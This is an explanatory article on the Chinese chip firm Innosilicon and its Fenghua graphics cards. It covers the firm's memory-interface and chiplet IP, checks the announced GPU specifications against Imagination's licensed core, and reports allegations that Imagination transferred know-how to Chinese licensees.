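# Innosilicon and its Fenghua graphics processors

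## Innosilicon's history and businesses

Innosilicon (芯动科技) is a private Chinese semiconductor company. It licenses circuit designs to other chipmakers and develops custom chips. Since 2021, it has also released its own graphics processing units (GPUs) under the name Fenghua, or Fantasy in English. A GPU does many simple calculations at once, which makes it well suited to drawing images and running AI models.

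The firm is small compared with Nvidia, but it is of interest because of its place in the supply chain. US export rules restrict the sale of the most powerful American AI chips to China, so Chinese developers increasingly depend on chips that Chinese firms can design and, ideally, manufacture at home. Besides a processor core, an AI chip needs circuits that move data to and from memory and between chips. The established suppliers of those circuits include two American companies, Cadence and Synopsys. Innosilicon sells Chinese alternatives and has built a complete GPU around them, so its record helps show how much of an AI chip China can supply for itself. Most public information about that record comes from Innosilicon's own announcements, which trade sites often reprint.

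### How a chip firm works without a factory

Like Nvidia, Innosilicon designs chips and pays a foundry to make them. Foundries, such as TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and SMIC in China, are factories that make chips designed by other firms. The designers describe the circuit in code, simulate it and turn it into a physical layout. They then send the layout to the foundry, a step called tape-out, and the foundry builds the circuits layer by layer on a silicon wafer. A packaging plant then cuts up the wafer, mounts each chip on a base with electrical contacts and tests it.

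An IP (intellectual property) core is a ready-made circuit design that one firm licenses to others for use in their chips. Zeng Linggang (曾令钢), in *芯动科技Innosilicon:半导体IP*, an article written for Innosilicon in about 2021, likens IP cores to a chip's component parts. The maker of a phone chip designs the part it knows best and licenses much of the rest, including the memory connection and the USB port. Designers like to use circuits that already work in someone else's chip because an error found after tape-out, when the design is sent for manufacturing, can delay the chip by months and require another production run.

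Zeng says that licensing IP cores is a hard way to make money. A trial run of a core on an advanced process costs millions of dollars, on top of test equipment and engineers, and a licence seldom brings the profits of scale that a successful finished product can. This probably helps explain why Innosilicon did not remain a pure licensing firm.

### Origins, ownership and the plan to go public

Zeng dates Innosilicon's founding to 2006, which matches the age the company later gave for itself. It began with interfaces for USB and for DDR, the standard working memory in computers. Zeng also says that in 2012 it became the first Chinese IP partner of HiSilicon, Huawei's chip-design arm. Its chief executive is Ao Hai. Zeng wrote of "hundreds" of staff. By April 2023, Wang Gang, the vice-president for marketing, credited the Fenghua GPUs to a team of more than 1,000 in Design & Reuse's *芯动科技风华GPU蝉联“年度行业突出贡献奖”*.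 In January 2026, Innosilicon (2026) reported over 1,000 staff in research and development alone. These are all the company's own figures, though such growth would fit a firm that had since added GPUs to its business.

Innosilicon's headquarters are most likely in Zhuhai. In July 2020 the company announced that it had settled in Hengqin, an island district of Zhuhai beside Macau, and the American analyst firm Jon Peddie Research also places it there. The announcement, Design & Reuse's *中国芯片行业一站式领军企业安家珠海 打造先进设计生态圈和创新名片* (2020), lists research centres in Wuhan, Xi'an, Suzhou, Shanghai and Ningbo and offices as far away as Toronto. Neither source describes the legal entities in Zhuhai and Wuhan or explains which one controls the other. Innosilicon's published profiles name no founders, shareholders or investors.

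A stock-market listing would have filled that gap. Innosilicon said in the July 2020 statement that it planned to list within two years, though the English version on its website omits the plan. That deadline passed in mid-2022, and no application or listing had come to light by early December 2026. Weak demand for chip shares is very unlikely to be the reason, at least recently. Global Times' *China's semiconductor companies speed up IPOs in 2026* (2026) describes a boom in such listings, and Enflame, the last of the four Chinese GPU firms that local media call the "four little dragons", joined Shanghai's STAR Market on 11 September 2026, according to 钛媒体's *「GPU四小龙」齐聚科创板，最后登陆的燧原成色如何？*. There is no public explanation, but Innosilicon may not have needed the money or may not have wanted the scrutiny.

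A firm that lists in China has to publish audited accounts and name its main shareholders. Innosilicon does not break down its revenue between licences, custom chips, mining machines and GPUs, so outsiders cannot tell which of these businesses funds the others.

### Memory interfaces and why they limit AI chips

The interfaces are the oldest of the four businesses, and the others draw on them. A memory interface is the part of a processor that exchanges data with the memory chips outside it. Its controller decides the order of reads and writes, and its physical layer, or PHY, turns the bits into electrical signals and back. Innosilicon sells the design for these circuits but makes no memory itself, a distinction made in HotHardware's *Innosilicon First To Ship LPDDR6 Memory IP At Blistering 14.4Gbps Speeds*.

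The engineering is difficult because the signals are so brief. At 32 billion bits a second on one line, each bit lasts 31.25 trillionths of a second, and light travels less than a centimetre in that time. A memory interface runs many such lines side by side, and the circuit has to keep them synchronized while each interferes with the lines next to it.

How much data gets through depends on the number of lines and the speed of each:

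bandwidth (GB/s) = bus width (bits) × data rate per pin (Gbit/s) ÷ 8

Dividing by eight converts bits into bytes, so a card with a 128-bit bus at 19 Gbit/s per pin has a bandwidth of 128 × 19 ÷ 8 = 304 GB/s. Manufacturers may use either unit. Innosilicon advertises "more than 5Tb/s" for a 256-bit bus at 21 Gbit/s per pin, which is correct in bits and comes to 672 GB/s.

For AI, memory bandwidth often matters more than processor speed. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read nearly all of the model's parameters from memory. A model with 8 billion parameters, each stored in one byte, takes up 8 GB. At 304 GB/s the chip can read those parameters 38 times a second, so a single user gets at most about 38 tokens a second, however fast the chip can multiply. The chip can produce more tokens in total when it serves many users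 together, because it can use each read for all of them.

The gap is also widening. Ao told an industry conference in November 2026 that AI computing power grows about threefold every two years, memory bandwidth 1.6-fold and the bandwidth of links between chips 1.4-fold, according to 快科技's *国产芯片IP巨头发力！芯动科技布局HBM4E、LPDDR6、GDDR7* (2026). Over ten years, those rates would multiply computing power by 243, memory bandwidth by about 10 and link bandwidth by about 5. Ao sells memory interfaces and so has a commercial reason to stress the gap, but these growth rates show why an AI chip designer would pay for a better interface.

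Innosilicon offers interfaces for three families of fast memory. GDDR chips sit around a GPU on the card and run each data line very fast. LPDDR is low-power memory, developed mainly for phones. HBM, or high-bandwidth memory, is a stack of memory chips placed right beside the processor, with a very wide bus. Most large AI accelerators (chips built mainly to train or run AI models) use it. An HBM3 stack has 1,024 data lines, so at 6.4 Gb/s per line the formula gives 819 GB/s (1,024 × 6.4 ÷ 8), which matches the company's older HBM3 figure. The table lists the newest interfaces as Ao presented them. The widths for GDDR7 and LPDDR6 are calculated from the stated speeds, and the bandwidths for HBM from the standard width of a stack.

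| Interface | Data rate per pin | Bus width | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDDR7 | up to 32 Gbit/s | about 450 bits | about 1.8 TB/s per card |
| LPDDR6 | up to 14.4 Gbit/s | at least 670 bits | 1.2 TB/s per card |
| HBM3E | 9.6 Gbit/s | 1,024 bits | 1.2 TB/s per stack |
| HBM4E | 12 to 16 Gbit/s (target) | 2,048 bits | 3.1 to 4.1 TB/s per stack |

The HBM4E row shows a target, and the lower end of it matches the speed of a competitor's design from a year and a half earlier. In April 2025 the Taiwanese design firm GUC sent TSMC a test chip for HBM4, the previous generation, with a rated speed of up to 12 Gbit/s, according to DIGITIMES's *GUC announces tape-out of the world's first HBM4 IP on TSMC N3P*.

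Innosilicon has a better claim to being early with LPDDR6. In January 2026 it announced that it had delivered an LPDDR6 interface to "a leading industry client". Each LPDDR6 channel has 24 data lines, compared with 16 for LPDDR5X, and its top speed is 43.2 GB/s instead of 19.2. Innosilicon says the standard was frozen in 2024 and that it delivered the interface within a few months. TrendForce's *SK hynix Develops 1c LPDDR6 DRAM with 33% Speed Gain* (2026) dates the standard's release to August 2025, which fits a January announcement better. Either way, the interface came before most of the memory. SK hynix planned to ship its LPDDR6 chips only in the second half of 2026. In August 2026 Innosilicon added that a major Korean memory maker would use the design. Design & Reuse's *Innosilicon’s LPDDR6 Memory IP Lands at Major Korean DRAM Maker* does not name the maker or include any comment from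 the Korean side.

This matters for Chinese AI chips because LPDDR can replace HBM in an AI accelerator (Kim, *Mass Production of Next-Generation Low-Power DRAM, CXMT, Imminent*, 2026). Financial News' *China's CXMT commercializes LPDDR6 before Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) reports that the Chinese memory maker CXMT announced mass production of LPDDR6 at the end of August 2026, with the phone maker Xiaomi as its first customer. Chinese firms now offer both the memory and the interface. But LPDDR6 is slower than HBM. On Ao's figures, a whole card of LPDDR6 delivers about as much bandwidth as one stack of HBM3E, and large accelerators carry several stacks.

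At least one other Chinese company offers such designs, although Zeng wrote that firms seeking replacements after the US sanctions found no other local supplier. In a March 2026 draft listing document on the Hong Kong exchange's site, HKEX, this competitor says it has interfaces for HBM3 and LPDDR5X and describes HBM3 as the core memory solution of current AI chips. Innosilicon advertises interfaces for the next generation of both. But the only AI-capable chips it has identified as using its memory interfaces are its own GPUs.

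### Links between chips

A chiplet is a small chip joined to others in one package so that they work as one processor. Zeng gives three reasons for splitting a large chip into chiplets. Every circuit on a single advanced chip has to move to the newest and most expensive process, even circuits that gain nothing from it. A design that should take six months can stretch to two years. A larger chip is also more likely to contain a flaw, so fewer than half the chips on a wafer may work.

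The pieces must then exchange data almost as fast as if they were a single chip, which is difficult. Innosilicon launched Innolink in 2020 to address this. Zeng says the link uses 0.2 picojoules per bit, a figure that no outside measurement supports. At that rate, moving a terabyte per second would take only 1.6 watts. Innosilicon describes Innolink as physically compatible with UCIe, the international chiplet standard that appeared in 2022, and now sells chiplet interfaces under the UCIe name. Physical compatibility would let customers combine chiplets from different suppliers, provided the higher layers of the protocol also match.

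Innosilicon has joined UALink, an open standard for connecting whole accelerators, whose backers include AMD, Google and Alibaba. It lets one accelerator read another's memory directly, without the overhead of ordinary networking. In June 2026 Innosilicon announced that the faster version of its UALink IP, at 224 Gbit/s a lane, had taped out and that licensing would begin in the second half of the year. Design & Reuse's *INNOSILICON Unveils Full Suite of High-Speed UALink IP* reports that the company describes the suite as widely deployed in large AI systems, but identifies none of them.

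### Customers, foundries and state projects

Innosilicon's 2020 profile, *About Us*, names HiSilicon, ZTE, AMD, Microsoft, Amazon and Micron as customers and describes the company as the only Chinese firm under contract with all six leading foundries. It also claims that the company took part in several projects under the state research programmes for core chips and software ("01") and for chipmaking equipment and processes ("02"). No customer statement or project document in the available record confirms these claims. The profile lists Fujitsu as the sixth foundry, but Zeng's article from about a year later lists Intel instead and still calls Innosilicon the only such firm in China.

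GlobalFoundries, one of the six, has an entry for Innosilicon on an events page. This suggests some dealings between the two, though the entry, including its customer list, reads like Innosilicon's own text. In September 2025 Innosilicon (2025) announced that it would exhibit at TSMC's North American forum for design partners. Neither appearance shows which designs a foundry has manufactured, or whether it would make an advanced AI chip for Innosilicon today.

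In its recent profile, Innosilicon reports more than 10 billion chips for over 300 clients. The total includes any chip that contains an Innosilicon design and does not distinguish an AI processor from a chip that needed only a USB connection.

### Custom chips, mining machines and GPUs

Innosilicon's custom-chip business can take on any or all of the work on a client's chip, from design and verification to packaging, testing and driver software, and it builds the company's own IP cores into the result. The company says this shortens development by more than 30%. In 2020 it claimed that all its custom designs on advanced processes had gone into volume production at the first attempt, which would be an exceptional record, but it did not list the projects.

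Cryptocurrency mining gave Innosilicon a product of its own. Mining machines compete to solve numerical puzzles for a reward in new coins, and because electricity is the main running cost, a chip that makes more attempts per watt is more profitable. Jon Peddie Research calls Innosilicon a "crypto mining manufacturer". The company describes this work less directly, referring to a "cryptographic GPU" that it mass-produced in 2018 with GDDR6 memory, and to circuits that run below 0.35 volts. Both make sense for mining, since lower voltage cuts power use steeply and the puzzle behind Ethereum, then one of the largest currencies, required a lot of memory bandwidth. It seems likely that mining let Innosilicon prove its GDDR6 interface in volume before it attempted a graphics card. Ethereum abandoned mining in September 2022, and Innosilicon does not include mining among the fields it now lists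 as its focus, which include AI, cars and multimedia. There are no sales figures for the mining machines.

Innosilicon's GPUs combine its other lines of work. The first, Fenghua No.1, uses a graphics core from the British firm Imagination Technologies, a choice Innosilicon announced in December 2021, according to Jon Peddie Research. The company added its own GDDR6X memory interface and Innolink, according to its announcement *芯动科技:首款国产高性能服务器级显卡GPU“风华1号”测试成功*, published by Design & Reuse. The announcement also lists cloud gaming, data centres and xinchuang desktops among the intended markets. Xinchuang is China's programme to replace foreign hardware and software in government and state-owned bodies, where buyers can care more about whether a graphics card is Chinese than whether it is as fast as Nvidia's.

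## The Fenghua graphics cards: specifications, demonstrations and tests

Innosilicon's partnership with Imagination was public more than a year before the first card appeared. In October 2020 Innosilicon's Roger Mao promised that a card for cloud gaming and data centres would reach the market "very soon", according to Imagination Technologies' *Innosilicon selects Imagination’s new BXT Multi-Core GPU IP for cloud computing*. Innosilicon has announced three generations of cards since then. The figures in the table come from Innosilicon, and no independent test of any of the cards is known.

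| | No.1, one chip | No.1, two chips | No.2 | No.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | November 2021 | November 2021 | August 2022 | September 2025 |
| 32-bit calculations | 5 TFLOPS | 10 TFLOPS | 1.5 TFLOPS | not given |
| 8-bit calculations | 25 TOPS | 50 TOPS | 12.5 TOPS | not given |
| Fill rate (gigapixels/s) | 160 | 320 | 48 | not given |
| Memory | up to 16 GB GDDR6X | up to 32 GB GDDR6X | 2 to 8 GB LPDDR | 112 GB or more HBM |
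| Memory bandwidth | 304 GB/s | 304 GB/s per chip | 102.4 GB/s | not given |
| Typical power | 20 to 50 W | not given | 4 to 15 W | not given |

TFLOPS and TOPS both measure trillions of calculations per second. Here TFLOPS covers calculations on 32-bit decimal numbers, which graphics mostly uses, and TOPS covers calculations on 8-bit whole numbers, which are precise enough to run many AI models. The fill rate is the number of pixels the chip can draw per second.

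### Fenghua No.1

Innosilicon announced in November 2021 that the first chips had come back from the factory and worked. In its statement, published by Design & Reuse, the company repeated an industry joke that Chinese GPU firms owe their valuations entirely to PowerPoint, but Innosilicon had a card to show.

The card makes most sense in a server. In cloud gaming, a server runs the game and streams the video to the player, so one card has to serve many people at once. TweakTown's *Innosilicon Type-B graphics card* lists the single-chip card's capacity as 16 users at 1080p or 32 at 720p. Sixteen users sharing 5 TFLOPS get about 0.3 TFLOPS each, which is closer to a phone than to a gaming PC. That suits the Android games and apps that Imagination describes as the main use.

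The larger card carries two of the same chips, joined by Innolink. This arrangement often works badly for a single game. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Fenghua GPU Aims for GeForce RTX 3060 Compute Performance* explains that each chip typically needs its own copy of the game's data, so 32 GB of memory may hold only 16 GB of unique data. Games also need special support to divide the work. This matters much less in a data centre, because each chip can serve its own users.

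The same article rated the single-chip card as comparable to Nvidia's GeForce RTX 2060 and the two-chip card as slightly above the RTX 3060, a mid-range gaming card from 2021. The second comparison was too generous even going by specifications alone, because the RTX 3060 has 3,584 arithmetic units that can each do a multiplication and an addition per clock cycle at about 1.78 GHz, for a total of 12.7 TFLOPS. By July 2022 Tom's Hardware was recalling the comparison as one between the RTX 3060 and the single-chip card. Notebookcheck's *Innosilicon unveils the Fantasy 1 GPU with single or dual-chip design* suggested that the single-chip card could match an RTX 3070. According to HotHardware's *PowerVR-Based Fenghua 1 GPU Makes A Splash In China*, Innosilicon's figures put the chip ahead of the RTX 3090 at drawing pixels and behind the RTX 3050 at calculation.

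### Checking the figures against the graphics core

The specifications of the licensed core explain most of this confusion. Imagination Technologies' *Imagination B-Series GPU IP selected for Innosilicon graphics card* (2021) identifies it as the BXT-32-1024. The name gives its output per clock cycle: 32 texels and 1,024 calculations on 32-bit numbers. A texel is one point of a texture, the flat image that a GPU wraps around an object to give it a surface. Frumusanu (2020), in *Imagination Announces B-Series GPU IP*, lists configurations of up to four such cores. Four of them at 1.25 GHz would deliver:

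4 × 1,024 × 1.25 billion = 5.12 trillion calculations a second

4 × 32 × 1.25 billion = 160 billion texels a second

Both results match the announcement, so Innosilicon's figures are credible as theoretical maximums. However, they do not establish how many cores the chip has. Notebookcheck counted nine, which would give the same totals at 0.56 GHz. Four is more likely, since the designs in Imagination's range had no more than four cores.

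The match also suggests that "160 gigapixels" is a texture rate, not a pixel rate. For the next core down, the BXT-16-512, Frumusanu lists 16 texels but 8 pixels per cycle. If the larger core has the same ratio, Fenghua No.1 can draw about 80 billion pixels a second. If this is an error, it may have begun with Imagination, whose product page lists the BXT-32-1024 at 32 "pixels per clock". It would explain the flattering comparison with the RTX 3090.

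The 25 TOPS that Innosilicon announced for AI fits less well. Imagination Technologies rates the core at 4,096 8-bit operations per cycle, so four cores would reach 20.5 TOPS at 1.25 GHz and 24.6 TOPS at 1.5 GHz. The second result is close to the 24 TOPS that Imagination Technologies' *Scalable, multi-core GPU IP for next-generation graphics* lists for the four-core version, along with 6 TFLOPS. Innosilicon may therefore have used a higher clock speed for AI than for graphics.

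All these calculations assume that every circuit is busy in every cycle. In a real game, the chip also waits for memory and for its driver, the software that turns a program's requests into instructions for the GPU. A new maker's GPU can lose much of its theoretical speed to these delays, and only testing would show how much.

### Demonstrations and sales of No.1

At the launch, Innosilicon ran Unigine Heaven, a standard 3D test scene, on what looked like an ordinary PC. Notebookcheck reported that the company gave the press no results. In December 2021, Stewart Randall, who writes for the news site TechNode, posted a video of the card running the T-Rex scene from GFXBench. The picture looked smooth, but the video had no frame counter and stopped before the results screen. Tom's Hardware pointed out that GFXBench is mainly a test for mobile devices.

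No one outside the company measured the power consumption either. Innosilicon gave typical figures of about 20 watts for heavy 4K desktop work and 50 watts for cloud rendering. In *PowerVR Returns?*, HotHardware doubted that a chip could render 160 gigapixels a second on 20 watts, and noted that the card had a six-pin power connector. A standard PC slot supplies up to 75 watts, so a card that never exceeded 50 would not need that connector. The two-chip card appeared to have two eight-pin connectors, which together can supply another 300 watts. Manufacturers leave a margin, but the connectors suggest that peak consumption is well above the typical figures. A smaller single-chip version had no power connector, so it has to stay within 75 watts.

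Imagination's design has an advantage in efficiency. It divides the picture into tiles and works out which surfaces are visible in each tile before colouring them. The chip therefore avoids colouring hidden surfaces and fetches less data from memory.

Software support was also uncertain. Innosilicon claimed that No.1 worked with Windows and with DirectX, the Microsoft interface that most Windows games use. But *Imagination and Innosilicon*, Imagination Technologies' case study of the card, omits DirectX from its list of interfaces and recommends the card for Android and Linux. In 2022, HotHardware relayed a Chinese report that No.1 supported the Chinese operating systems UOS and Kylin on computers with x86, ARM or Chinese Loongson processors. This support matters more for the xinchuang market than Windows games do.

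Samples had reached interested companies by the end of 2021. Imagination later wrote that the card had enjoyed "great success" with data centres and desktop users, but it gave no sales figures, and a licensor has good reason to praise a customer's product. In an April 2023 statement carried by Design & Reuse, Innosilicon said that No.1 and No.2 were both in commercial use in volume and led in benchmarks, but it named no buyers and gave no quantities or scores. It also said that the Fenghua line had won an award from the digital-entertainment industry for the second time in a row. Some sales therefore seem likely, but their scale is unknown.

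### Fenghua No.2

In August 2022 Innosilicon launched the Fenghua No.2, a small chip with less than a third of the computing power of a single No.1 chip. The press had expected a faster card. In July Tom's Hardware had previewed the No.2 as a board with two GPUs and 10 TFLOPS, which are the specifications of the two-chip No.1.

The new chip was for laptops, office desktops and industrial equipment. Wilson reported in *Innosilicon’s Fantasy 2 GPU Aims For The Entry-Level & Low-Power Segment* a power range of 4 to 15 watts, low enough for cooling without a fan. If the chip needs all 15 watts to reach 1.5 TFLOPS, it does 0.1 TFLOPS per watt, the same as No.1 at 50 watts. If it needs only 5 watts, it is three times as efficient. The launch reports do not give the power at which Innosilicon measured the peak speed, so the efficiency gain could be large or zero.

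No.2 probably uses the same kind of core as No.1. A single BXT-32-1024 at 1.5 GHz would deliver 1.54 TFLOPS and 48 billion texels a second, almost exactly the announced 1.5 TFLOPS and 48 gigapixels. HotHardware's *Chinese IP House Innosilicon Demonstrates Power Sipping Fenghua No. 2* said the presentation did not mention Imagination, but also expected an Imagination design. The AI figure again does not match. One such core would reach 6.1 TOPS, about half the announced 12.5, so the chip may contain a separate AI circuit, or Innosilicon may have counted operations differently.

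The memory figures are not consistent either. Innosilicon advertised LPDDR5X memory at 10 Gbit/s per pin and, according to Wilson, a bandwidth of up to 102.4 GB/s. At 10 Gbit/s, a 64-bit bus would give 80 GB/s and a 128-bit bus 160 GB/s. The 102.4 GB/s figure matches a 128-bit bus at 6.4 Gbit/s, the ordinary top speed of the older LPDDR5. Innosilicon may have advertised the fastest speed its interface could reach alongside the bandwidth of a card with slower memory.

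The software demonstration was an advance on No.1. Innosilicon ran Windows 11 on stage and showed Unigine Heaven in DirectX 11 mode, along with design software and other 3D tests. HotHardware had never seen No.1 run DirectX. A working DirectX 11 driver lets a card run many Windows programs, but DirectX 11 dates from 2009 and many recent games require DirectX 12. Reports of the demonstration give no frame rates. HotHardware wanted to test both generations but noted that No.1 did not appear to have left China.

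### Fenghua No.3

Innosilicon had planned to unveil No.3 in 2022. In April 2023 its marketing chief said that a GPU with ray tracing, which simulates the paths of light rays to produce realistic shadows and reflections, would reach the market soon. No.3 launched in September 2025. Tom's Hardware's *China's latest GPU arrives with claims of CUDA compatibility and RT support*, TechRadar's *A Chinese company has launched a CUDA-compatible GPU* and Law (2025), in *China's Innosilicon Unveils Fenghua 3 GPU; Supports DX12 And Hardware Ray Tracing*, all relied on a report by the Chinese site ITHome, so they add little confirmation of it.

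According to these reports, No.3 has at least 112 GB of HBM and is meant for AI, scientific computing, engineering design, medical imaging and games. It supports DirectX 12 and hardware ray tracing. Innosilicon showed the card playing *Tomb Raider*, *Delta Force* and *Valorant*, apparently smoothly, but gave no frame rates, resolution or settings. *Valorant* runs well on very modest hardware, so running it smoothly is weak evidence of a flagship GPU's performance.

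Some of the other features are for professional users. The card can drive six 8K monitors at 30 Hz, which is adequate for still images and drawings but slow for games. Innosilicon also calls it the first Chinese graphics card to support YUV444, a video format that stores full colour for every pixel. Common video formats share one colour sample among several pixels, which blurs thin coloured lines and small text. The company also claims that the card is the first in the world to support DICOM, the standard for medical images, natively, so that hospitals could view scans on ordinary monitors. DICOM specifies how bright each shade of grey should look, and a graphics card can correct a monitor's output to match. It cannot make a dim monitor brighter or increase its contrast, so No.3 would not make every office screen suitable for diagnosis.

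A card with so much HBM would be far too expensive for most gamers. Tom's Hardware assumed that other versions would follow.

### What the RISC-V part does

Tom's Hardware wrote that No.3 uses RISC-V, an open instruction set for processors, in place of Imagination's PowerVR designs, and that it borrows from a project called Nanhu V3. This is probably a misunderstanding, because Nanhu is a design for a CPU core, the general-purpose kind of processor that runs an operating system. Much of its circuitry is for running a single sequence of instructions quickly, partly by reordering them. A GPU instead applies each instruction to many numbers at once, such as 128 in each arithmetic cluster of the BXT core. A GPU also needs circuits for textures and ray tracing, which a CPU core lacks.

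TechRadar more plausibly describes a RISC-V CPU combined with a graphics processor, and Law also treats the two as separate parts. The RISC-V core would then manage the chip, for instance by distributing work to the graphics cores and controlling power. GPUs already contain small processors for such jobs, and Frumusanu mentions one in Imagination's designs. Engineers could in principle build a GPU from many RISC-V cores with wide arithmetic units, but basing it on a core like Nanhu would be wasteful.

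On this reading, RISC-V does not indicate who designed the graphics cores. Innosilicon describes No.3 as home-grown from the ground up but does not name the graphics architecture.

### What CUDA compatibility could mean

CUDA is Nvidia's software platform for running general calculations on a GPU. Much AI and scientific software depends on it, so a rival chip that could run this software would be easier to adopt. The claim of "compatibility" could mean three different things.

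The easiest way to run a CUDA program on No.3 is to recompile its source code with Innosilicon's compiler. This works only for people who have the source code, and Innosilicon has to supply its own versions of Nvidia's mathematical libraries because those are closed-source. Code tuned for Nvidia's hardware may run correctly but slowly.

Translation lets a finished CUDA program run on another company's chip without the program's source code. CUDA programs call Nvidia's software for tasks such as reserving memory or starting a calculation, and a translation layer redirects each call to the equivalent function for the other chip. Many programs also contain their GPU code in an intermediate form called PTX, which the layer can convert into the other chip's instructions. A program can fail if it uses a function that the layer does not cover, and Nvidia keeps adding functions.

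The hardest ability to provide is running Nvidia binaries directly, including code compiled into the machine instructions of a particular Nvidia GPU. Nvidia does not fully document those instructions, and they change between generations. A competitor would have to reproduce them in hardware or emulate them, which is usually much slower.

None of the launch reports specifies which of these Innosilicon claims. Recompilation seems the most likely because it requires the least work. The demonstrations do not help identify the type of compatibility, since the games used graphics interfaces such as DirectX, not CUDA. Support for DeepSeek and Qwen models would not prove CUDA compatibility either. Developers usually run those models through frameworks such as PyTorch, and a chipmaker can write its own connection to PyTorch without CUDA compatibility.

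This claim is easy to confuse with the arrival of CUDA on RISC-V, which Xu (2025) called the biggest news of the July 2025 RISC-V summit in China. Nvidia planned to let a RISC-V processor serve as the main CPU in a computer that has an Nvidia GPU. This does not let other companies' GPUs run CUDA programs.

### Fitting a language model into 112 GB

Innosilicon says one No.3 card can run models of 32 or 72 billion parameters, and eight cards can run models of 671 or 685 billion. It names the model families as DeepSeek V3, R1 and V3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3. Readers can check whether a model fits in memory by multiplying its parameter count by two bytes at 16-bit precision, or by one byte at 8-bit.

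| Model size | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 8 bits | Memory available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion | 64 GB | 32 GB | 112 GB (one card) |
| 72 billion | 144 GB | 72 GB | 112 GB (one card) |
| 671 billion | 1,342 GB | 671 GB | 896 GB (eight cards) |
| 685 billion | 1,370 GB | 685 GB | 896 GB (eight cards) |

The claims therefore hold only at 8 bits or fewer for the two largest sizes and the 72-billion-parameter model. Running them this way is reasonable, and DeepSeek released V3 largely in an 8-bit format. The card must also store the key-value cache, which is the model's record of the text so far. For Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion parameters, the cache takes about 0.33 MB per token at 16 bits, so the 40 GB left on one card could hold roughly 120,000 tokens, shared among all users.

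A model that fits in memory can still run slowly. For a single user, the card has to read all 72 GB for every token. A bandwidth of 1 TB/s would therefore allow at most 14 tokens a second, which would feel slow for a long answer, while 4 TB/s would allow at most 56, which would be quite comfortable. Innosilicon has not published No.3's bandwidth, so either could be true.

DeepSeek V3's speed is harder to estimate. The model uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, which greatly reduces the amount of data the cards must read. But the eight cards have to exchange intermediate results many times per token, and a slow connection between them can leave them idle. The launch reports don't give the connection's speed or the number of tokens per second for any model.

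### Availability of No.3

Law reported in September 2025 that Innosilicon had not said when the first products would appear. In early December 2026, there was still no public evidence of a delivery, a price, a downloadable driver, an independent test or a successor. Innosilicon could have sold cards privately to data centres or state bodies, which often do not publish their purchases. A private launch would fit the card's other markets less well, because gamers, designers and hospitals would need a price and a driver before they could use it.

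## Foreign designs, US export controls and access to factories

When Innosilicon announced Fenghua No.1, it called the card the first domestic (国产) high-performance GPU for servers. The card's graphics core is BXT, a British design that Imagination Technologies had publicly licensed to Innosilicon in 2020. In Imagination's December 2021 statement on the finished card, Innosilicon's Roger Mao said that his company had found "the right partner".

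Innosilicon openly disclosed that it licensed the chip's British graphics core, and it designed much of the rest of the chip itself. Whether that makes the card domestic depends on what the buyer wants. A government office that wants a card whose supply no foreign government can cut off needs to know the terms on which Innosilicon may use the British design, and whether a factory can keep making the chip.

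### The Imagination licence

Imagination sells two kinds of licence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese GPU designers received key technologies from British company Imagination Technology*. A standard licence gives the customer a finished GPU design, documentation and sometimes help fitting the design into a chip. An architectural licence lets the customer design its own GPU, including the arithmetic units, caches and internal connections. If its engineers understand the technology well enough, the customer can then develop later cores itself instead of returning to Imagination for each one, as a standard licensee must.

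In the December 2021 statement, James Liu, Imagination's general manager for China, said Innosilicon had an architectural licence. Neither company has published the terms, so it is unclear how long the licence lasts or whether Innosilicon could keep using the technology if Imagination had to stop supplying it.

Innosilicon probably made little use of this freedom in No.1, since Imagination identified the core by its catalogue name and the card's speed matches the catalogue figures. But in August 2022 Innosilicon showed No.2 running a DirectX 11 test. In *Imagination's GPU Adds DirectX 11*, Byrne presents DirectX 11 support as a new feature of the DXD, a core for PCs and game servers that Imagination launched in 2023 as a successor to the BXT. Innosilicon's engineers had therefore either changed the hardware or had software that translated DirectX requests into an interface the core already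 supported. Either would have taken more work than plugging in a purchased core.

No.3 differs even more from Imagination's standard products. The DXD supports only the baseline version of DirectX 11 and, in its default configuration, does not accelerate ray tracing. Innosilicon says No.3 supports DirectX 12 and hardware ray tracing. If that is right, No.3 does not use a standard DXD, but it could still use a modified Imagination design.

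### The alleged transfer of know-how

In December 2024 the British charity UK-China Transparency (UKCT) alleged that Imagination had begun passing core technology to the Chinese GPU firms Moore Threads, Biren and Innosilicon in 2020. Imagination's owner is Canyon Bridge, a private equity firm that bought it in 2017 with money from China Reform, a Chinese state investor.

The allegation rests on testimony from former insiders. One, a former Imagination employee, told UKCT that the architectural deals had three parts, according to Tom's Hardware. Customers received the usual designs, documents and support. Imagination's senior architects also taught them directly, which the source said the company had previously done only for Apple. Imagination also wrote new documents for them about its internal specifications, design processes and verification methods, the tests that catch errors before manufacturing.

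The teaching and the new documents would matter more than the designs, because they could give a customer the knowledge to compete with Imagination. Engineers can see from a finished design what Imagination built, but they can seldom tell why it chose that solution or which alternatives failed.

Much less is public about Innosilicon than about Moore Threads and Biren. Tom's Hardware includes it among the customers the former employee named, but gives no dates, documents or engineers in connection with it. Computing's *UK chip designer denies accusations of AI technology transfers to China* describes claims by two whistleblowers and mentions Moore Threads and Biren but not Innosilicon. Innosilicon has publicly acknowledged using Imagination's technology, while Moore Threads and Biren say their architectures are their own.

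Imagination denies wrongdoing. It told UKCT that architectural licences are normal in the industry, that the materials vary by customer, and that licensees need training to adapt the technology for their permitted uses. It also denied transferring its proprietary know-how and argued that equipping customers to replace it would make no strategic sense. A narrower statement, quoted by Computing, denies any transaction "with the aim of" helping a state use the technology for state or military purposes, which leaves open what the customers learned.

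The two sides therefore agree that Imagination trained some licensees, but disagree about how much it taught them and why. Training alone is weak evidence of a plan to strip the company, because any customer must learn a good deal about a GPU to modify it safely. The former employee also expected Imagination to close once the transfer was complete, but it did not. Its staff fell from 804 in mid-2017 to 520 in 2023, but it had also lost Apple, its biggest customer.

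Ron Black, Imagination's former chief executive, told Parliament's Business and Trade Committee in May 2026 that the company's owner, China Reform, had invited him to a teahouse in Beijing and asked him to work for it directly. He said his task would have been to transfer the technology and knowledge of Imagination's British engineers to Chinese engineers, and then to lay off the British staff. The transcript, *Oral evidence* (2026), records that he refused and later lost his job.

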